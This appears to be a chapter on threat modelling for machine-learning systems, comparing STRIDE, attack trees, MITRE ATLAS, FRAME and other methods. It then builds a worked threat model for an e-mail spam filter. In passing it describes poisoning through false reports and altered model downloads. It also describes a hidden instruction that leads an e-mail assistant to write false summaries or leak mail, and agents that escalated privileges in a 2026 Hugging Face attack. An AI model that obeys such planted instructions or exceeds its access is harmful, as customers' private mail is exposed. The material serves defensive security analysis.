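Some attacks on models don't fit these categories well. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* works through a small image classifier called Husky AI. Attacks that alter an image to cause a wrong answer were hard to place. The main text treats them as spoofing, but the appendix lists similar attacks under tampering. The label matters little once an attack is on the list, but an engineer who relies on the categories for ideas might never think of an attack that fits none of them well.

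Coordinated false reports are easier to miss. A spammer who uses a genuine account isn't impersonating anyone, and the firm invites customers to send reports. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection against changes and additions by unauthorised third parties, so a paying customer's false report doesn't violate it. The firm should also consider what harm each authorised person could do.

### Methods written for machine learning

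STRIDE-AI adapts STRIDE's six threat categories to machine learning. The engineer lists assets such as raw data, labelled data and predictions, works out how each could fail, and matches each failure to a STRIDE threat.

Mauri and Damiani applied this to a system that predicts faults at power stations. Small computers at the stations sign the sensor readings, which prevents an attacker from inserting false ones. But the energy company adds the labels later, so the signatures don't cover them, and an attacker on the company's platform could still change them. The researchers followed the training data from one component to the next and found this gap, which a general warning about poisoning wouldn't have revealed.

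Mauri and Damiani then ranked two threats with *DREAD*, which averages five scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing averaged 4.0 (5, 2, 4, 2 and 7) and tampering averaged 4.4 (7, 2, 6, 2 and 5). Three more points for spoofing in any one category would have reversed the order. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that DREAD is no longer recommended as the only ranking method.

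Microsoft's guidance for machine learning, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), consists of review questions and a list of attacks with defences. It advises developers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its supplier. Its review questions include who can contribute to the data, how the developer would notice poisoning, and whether the developer could restore an earlier model. The e-mail firm would have to answer that any customer can contribute and that its weekly test would probably miss targeted poisoning.

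The guidance gives most attacks a fixed severity, such as "critical" for targeted poisoning and "important" for indiscriminate poisoning. These ratings don't show how likely an attack is on a particular system.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, has a broader scope. It divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and lists 78 risks, some of which need no attacker. For example, a model's outputs can end up in its own training data. This could happen at the e-mail firm if analysts see the filter's score before deciding, because their decisions become labels and may repeat the filter's mistakes.

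McGraw and colleagues put adversarial examples first among their ten most important risks, although they say these may receive disproportionate attention. They also say that each design deserves its own analysis, with their list as a starting point.

### Attack trees

An *attack tree* starts with an attacker's goal and breaks it down into ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, while others contain steps that the attacker must all complete. If the engineer can estimate the attacker's costs, they add up the costs of required steps and take the lowest cost among alternatives.

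Suppose a fraudster wants to get a scam delivered to one of the firm's customers. The costs here are invented:

- Reword the scam until the filter passes it: $300.
- Get the filter to hold the scam ($50) and deceive the analyst ($200): $250.
- Open accounts ($400) and mark similar scams as wanted for several weeks ($600): $1,000.
- Train a substitute filter ($800) and use it to calculate small edits ($500): $1,300.
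- Publish an altered model ($500) and persuade an engineer to use it ($2,000): $2,500.

The cheapest route costs $250. If the firm trains its analysts so well that deceiving one costs $900, that route rises to $950, but the fraudster can reword the scam for $300 instead. The training therefore raises the cost of the attack by only $50. Doubling the cost of the small edits wouldn't raise it at all.

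Mauri and Damiani use similar trees to find the conditions an attack needs. They removed the branch for inserting false data because the sensor readings were signed, but kept the branch for changing labels. A tree covers only one goal and can't include a route nobody has thought of.

### Catalogues of known attacks

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue can help find attack routes that a threat model has missed. It groups *techniques*, the methods attackers use, under *tactics*, the aims those methods serve. One tactic covers ways of gaining access to a model, and another covers preparations such as training a substitute model. In September 2025 the catalogue had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 release has 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, so a threat model should state which release its author used.

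Like any catalogue of reported attacks, ATLAS has gaps. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, with 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They report that ATLAS didn't cover several of these at the time, including some ways of stealing commercial language models. They used a language model to extract the threats, so some of the apparent gaps may be errors in extraction or matching.

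In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They intend this common language to inform later standards and practice guides. An engineer can use it to describe an attack precisely, but it includes no procedure for finding the attacks that matter to a particular firm.

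### Scoring attacks with FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, try to automate the ranking. A person who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it and one chosen attacker. Software then scores each attack on a fixed list:

1. It multiplies scores between 0 and 1 for the conditions the attack needs, such as access to the training data. It then puts the results on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible.
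2. It estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments on similar systems.
3. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. If the attack has digital and physical versions, it combines their likelihoods as 1 − (1 − digital)(1 − physical).
4. It combines the severities of the possible harms as 1 minus the product of (1 − severity).
5. It multiplies likelihood by impact and by 10.

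Suppose a digital attack has a feasibility of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.8, which gives a likelihood of 0.72. If it causes two harms with severities of 0.5 and 0.4, the impact is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the final score is about 5.0. The paper's impact formula omits the initial "1 −", which would give harmless attacks the highest impact, but its text shows that the term was intended.

The most feasible attack gets a feasibility score of 1 even on a well-protected system, so the scores are better for ranking attacks on one system than for comparing the safety of two systems.

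Shapira and colleagues also update a score after adversarial training by multiplying it by the attack's new success rate, so a score of 6.0 falls to 1.8 if 30% of attacks still succeed. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If 80% of attacks succeeded both before and after training, this rule would cut the score by a fifth although nothing had improved. Multiplying the old score by the ratio of the new success rate to the old one would correct this.

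The next table compares all eight methods and gives examples of what each can miss.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What the method produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram with STRIDE | A diagram of the system | Threats to each element | Harm by authorised people; some model errors |
| Microsoft's 2019 guidance | Answers to review questions | Threats with severities and defences | Prompt injection; deceived analysts |
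| Berryville's 78 risks | The system's parts, matched to nine components | Risks for each component | Prompt injection; deceived analysts |
| STRIDE-AI | A list of assets | Failures and threats for each asset | False labels from authorised users |
| Attack tree | One attacker's goal | Routes to the goal, with costs if known | Other goals; routes nobody thought of |
| MITRE ATLAS | A system to compare with the catalogue | Known techniques, defences and cases | Unreported attacks; accidents |
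| NIST's taxonomy | An attack to classify | Its type and the attacker it assumes | Accidents; attacks on the computing platform |
| FRAME | A questionnaire on one system and one attacker | A ranked list of attacks | Malicious code in model files; deceived analysts |

### Do these methods help?

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. For each system, people who worked on it filled in the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning discussed the results and scored them together. The people who worked on the systems consistently agreed with the rankings, and the experts gave the results an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

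One of the six was an e-mail security system similar to the e-mail firm's filter. The attacker chosen for this system could send e-mails and see whether they arrived.

| Highest-ranked attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Send variations of an e-mail and see which arrive | 7.48 |
| Prepare an e-mail on a substitute model trained on public data | 6.87 |
| Prepare an e-mail on a substitute trained on the system's own data | 6.48 |
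| Reconstruct e-mails from the training data | 6.22 |
| Find out whether a particular e-mail was in the training data | 4.47 |

The two privacy attacks scored highly because e-mails are sensitive and legally protected. The ranking could be useful because a team that thought only about evasion might have overlooked these attacks.

The test gives only weak evidence that the ranking is correct. The owners and experts saw FRAME's list without first ranking the attacks independently, and people may agree with any plausible list. Shapira and colleagues also didn't compare FRAME with another method. The success rates come from a dataset that a language model extracted from papers, more than half of them on computer vision. A check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

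To find out what three threat modelling methods miss, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied them to a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, July 2026). They compared the results with a list of ten common risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. One of the ten risks didn't apply to the system.

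Of the remaining nine risks, one method found three and the other two found four each. All three found data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information, and two found prompt injection. None found supply-chain weaknesses or *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe. A firm that relied on any of these methods could therefore miss an altered model download or an assistant with unnecessary access to customers' mail.

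Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. One wrote about data leaks through cloud services: "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team gave its lowest ratings to the methods' coverage of threats involving people. It preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own software.

The study covers only one system, and the team read a report on the results instead of applying the methods. Different analysts might have found more. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier work by Scandariato and colleagues, who found that STRIDE is fairly slow and that analysts using it overlook threats.

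Who takes part in threat modelling may matter as much as the method. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures of background). The link between a machine learning background and concern wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.101 and 0.056). With only 12 people, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means little, so the survey doesn't show that machine learning specialists are less concerned.

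The professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most serious of the STRIDE threats. Most were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. But elevation of privilege was central to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents started on one worker and gained administrative access.

Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two security puzzles. In one, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more of the students recognised a connection between machine learning and security. The students had volunteered as security enthusiasts, and the study measured their opinions, not their ability to find threats.

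None of these studies followed a system after threat modelling to see whether it suffered fewer successful attacks. They also didn't compare teams that used a method with teams that simply discussed the system for the same length of time. An engineer can reasonably use these methods to find overlooked threats, but has no measurements showing that they reduce risk.

### A threat model for the e-mail filter

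The e-mail firm begins with its assets. It wants to protect correct decisions about messages, prompt delivery, customers' private mail, its login keys and its reputation. Keeping its filter model secret matters less, because anyone can download the public model it came from.

The firm considers three kinds of attacker. A spammer or fraudster can send messages, open an account and report messages, but doesn't know the filter's parameters. A malicious publisher can put an altered model on a hub. An intruder can steal an engineer's account and use its permissions. The firm also includes its own mistakes in the threat model, because a bad release harms customers even if nobody meant it to.

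It then lists the data and commands that cross trust boundaries.

| What crosses the boundary | Who can influence it | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message to the scoring service | Anyone who can send e-mail | Small perturbation; rewritten message |
| Held message to the analyst and the assistant | Anyone who can send e-mail | Deceived analyst; hidden instruction |
| Customer's report to the training data | Any customer | Coordinated false reports |
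| Model files to the engineer's machine | The publisher and the hub | Altered model download |
| New model to the scoring service | The training job and the engineer who approves it | Bad retraining run |
| New score limits to the scoring service | The engineer on duty | Stolen engineer's account |

The firm estimates the chance and damage of each threat over the next year with only its present controls in place. The figures in the next table are invented. The last column shows whether an analysis limited to bounded perturbations would include the threat.

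| Threat | Chance | Damage | Expected loss | In a purely numerical analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewritten message:** a fraudster rewords a scam until it gets through | 90% | $60,000 | $54,000 | No |
| **Coordinated false reports:** accounts mark scams as wanted | 20% | $150,000 | $30,000 | No |
| **Deceived analyst:** an analyst releases a convincing scam | 50% | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
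| **Bad retraining run:** the firm releases a faulty model | 30% | $80,000 | $24,000 | No |
| **Altered model download:** a model file steals mail and keys | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | No |
| **Stolen engineer's account:** an intruder loosens the score limits | 3% | $400,000 | $12,000 | No |
| **Hidden instruction:** the assistant writes a false summary | 10% | $30,000 | $3,000 | No |
| **Small perturbation:** a spammer calculates changes to a few characters | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

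The firm should check how much the ranking of threats depends on its guesses. If an altered download were ten times more likely, its expected loss would be $200,000, the largest in the table. If it were ten times less likely, the loss would be $2,000, the same as for small perturbations. The firm doesn't need to settle which estimate is right before acting, because opening model files on a separate machine costs little. If small perturbations were ten times more likely, their expected loss would be $20,000, still less than that of any of the top four threats.

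The rows aren't independent. An analyst who releases a scam also gives it a false training label, which may help the next scam get through. The firm therefore shouldn't treat the sum of the losses as a forecast.

Each threat needs a control and a test that could show the control failing.

| Threat | Main control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten message | Give more weight to the sender's record | Have people reword 500 scams, check that they still make sense and count how many get through | A scam from a stolen account with a good record |
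| Coordinated false reports | Limit the reports used per account | Add false reports to a copy of the training data, retrain and send new scams | Many accounts that each send few reports |
| Deceived analyst | Have analysts decide before seeing the score | Mix harmless imitation scams with held messages | A scam better than the imitations |
| Bad retraining run | Block releases that fail a fixed test | Swap some labels on purpose and check that the system blocks the release | Errors on messages the test doesn't cover |
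| Altered model download | Open files on an isolated machine and pin them by hash | Load a harmless file that tries to contact an outside address | A backdoor in the parameters |
| Stolen engineer's account | Require a second approval for large changes | Try to change the limits from one account | Two stolen accounts, or a dishonest pair |
| Hidden instruction | Give the assistant one message and no web access | Hide an instruction to open a web address and check the network log | A false summary |
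| Small perturbation | Remove scores from message headers | Calculate small edits on a substitute filter and send the results | An attacker with a better substitute |

A test result should include the number of trials as well as a pass or fail. If the firm sends its analysts 50 imitation scams and they catch them all, it can be about 95% confident that they would release fewer than 6% of similar messages. If they caught all of only ten imitations, that limit would be about 26%.

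For false reports, the firm could repeat the test with 20, 200 and 2,000 reports to see roughly how many the attack needs. If 200 are enough and the firm uses at most five reports per account, a spammer needs at least 40 accounts to get that many counted. The firm can then set an alarm well below 40 accounts.

Each row also needs an owner and a decision. Husky AI's threat model records whether each threat is mitigated, partly mitigated or accepted, and suggests tests for many of them. Embrace The Red recommends storing this information in the bug tracker engineers already use. The development team in the July 2026 study wanted clear ownership and threats linked to its work tickets.

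### When to include a numerical robustness test

Small perturbations come last in the firm's table, but they may still be worth testing. A model that fails when a few characters change will probably also fail when a fraudster rewords whole sentences, and a computer can test thousands of small edits overnight.

The test is particularly useful for comparing weekly versions. If the filter catches 80% of 1,000 altered scams one week and 75% of the same scams the next, the drop is unlikely to be chance, and an engineer should look for a change in the training data or the release process before approving the new version. This comparison is useful even if spammers don't calculate small edits.

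The firm would have a stronger reason to test small perturbations if it added an image model to recognise bank logos in scams. A fraudster wants the logo to look genuine, so the altered image has to stay fairly close to a known original. The fraudster could also calculate the changes on a public model. A norm limit would describe this attack reasonably well, but the firm should also test the blurred and cropped logos that real phishers use.

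The firm shouldn't run an expensive test whose result can't change a decision. If it has already rejected adversarial training because of the cost and would release the same model whatever the score, it would do better to spend the money on testing its analysts. But if two pretrained models have similar accuracy and price, the firm could use a robustness test to choose between them.

### The danger of an unranked checklist

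A broad threat model can become too long to use. Microsoft's threat modelling tool suggested 96 threats for Husky AI, and Embrace The Red says engineers often complain that the tool produces too much noise. McGraw and colleagues call their own list of 78 risks "somewhat dauntingly large". A team might tick off every item without fixing anything, whereas robust accuracy at least gives the team one number to improve.

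Leaving most threats off the list doesn't protect the system from them. In the e-mail firm's invented table, a purely numerical analysis would cover $2,000 of expected loss and omit the seven larger entries. It is better to search broadly and then cut the list. Husky AI's author chose nine machine learning threats to test, but accepted the risk that someone might delete the system's key for the Bing search service, because the key had little value.

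The firm can use a similar rule and keep a threat in the main table only if it will pay for a control, run a test, watch for a warning sign or have a named person accept the risk. The other threats go into an appendix, which the firm reviews when the system changes.

Catalogues can help with the ranking. MITRE now gives each ATLAS technique a maturity grade based on the evidence for its use, such as "feasible" for a technique that has worked in research. Cunningham (2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by this grade. A firm with little time could start with techniques backed by stronger evidence, but a low grade may only mean that nobody has noticed or reported a real attack.

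A shared catalogue can also make discussions less superficial. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. But the three methods in the July 2026 study had their own lists of threats and still missed five of the nine relevant risks. The firm therefore needs to consult a catalogue and also ask its analysts, engineers and help-desk staff what could go wrong.

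If the firm kept only the three threats with the largest expected losses, it would drop the altered model download, which could do by far the most damage. It should therefore also review every threat that could put it out of business, even those it considers unlikely.

### When to reopen the threat model

Embrace The Red calls threats and mitigations "a moving target", because a defence that worked yesterday may not work today. The e-mail firm should review its threat model at least once a year, and immediately after any of these events:

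- **A component changes.** The firm chooses another pretrained model, adds a source of training data or gives the assistant a new permission.
- **Outsiders gain access.** The firm shows scores to customers or lets them run the filter on their own computers, where they can study its parameters.
- **A test fails or an attack succeeds.** Analysts release several imitation scams, or an investigation finds a group of fraudulent accounts.
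- **Attacks become easier.** Criminals start selling a tool for evading e-mail filters, or researchers show that poisoning needs fewer examples than the firm assumed.
- **A similar company suffers an attack.** Marshall and colleagues recommend collecting news of attacks on similar products and asking what the same attack would do to one's own.

Suppose the analysts ask for an assistant that can search customers' mail and open web addresses. A hidden instruction could then make the assistant leak private messages, not just produce a false summary. If the chance of an attack stays at 10% but the damage rises from $30,000 to $1 million, the expected loss rises from $3,000 to $100,000. The threat would move from second-to-last in the table to first, even though the model and its robust accuracy hadn't changed. The firm should therefore update the threat model before it grants this access.
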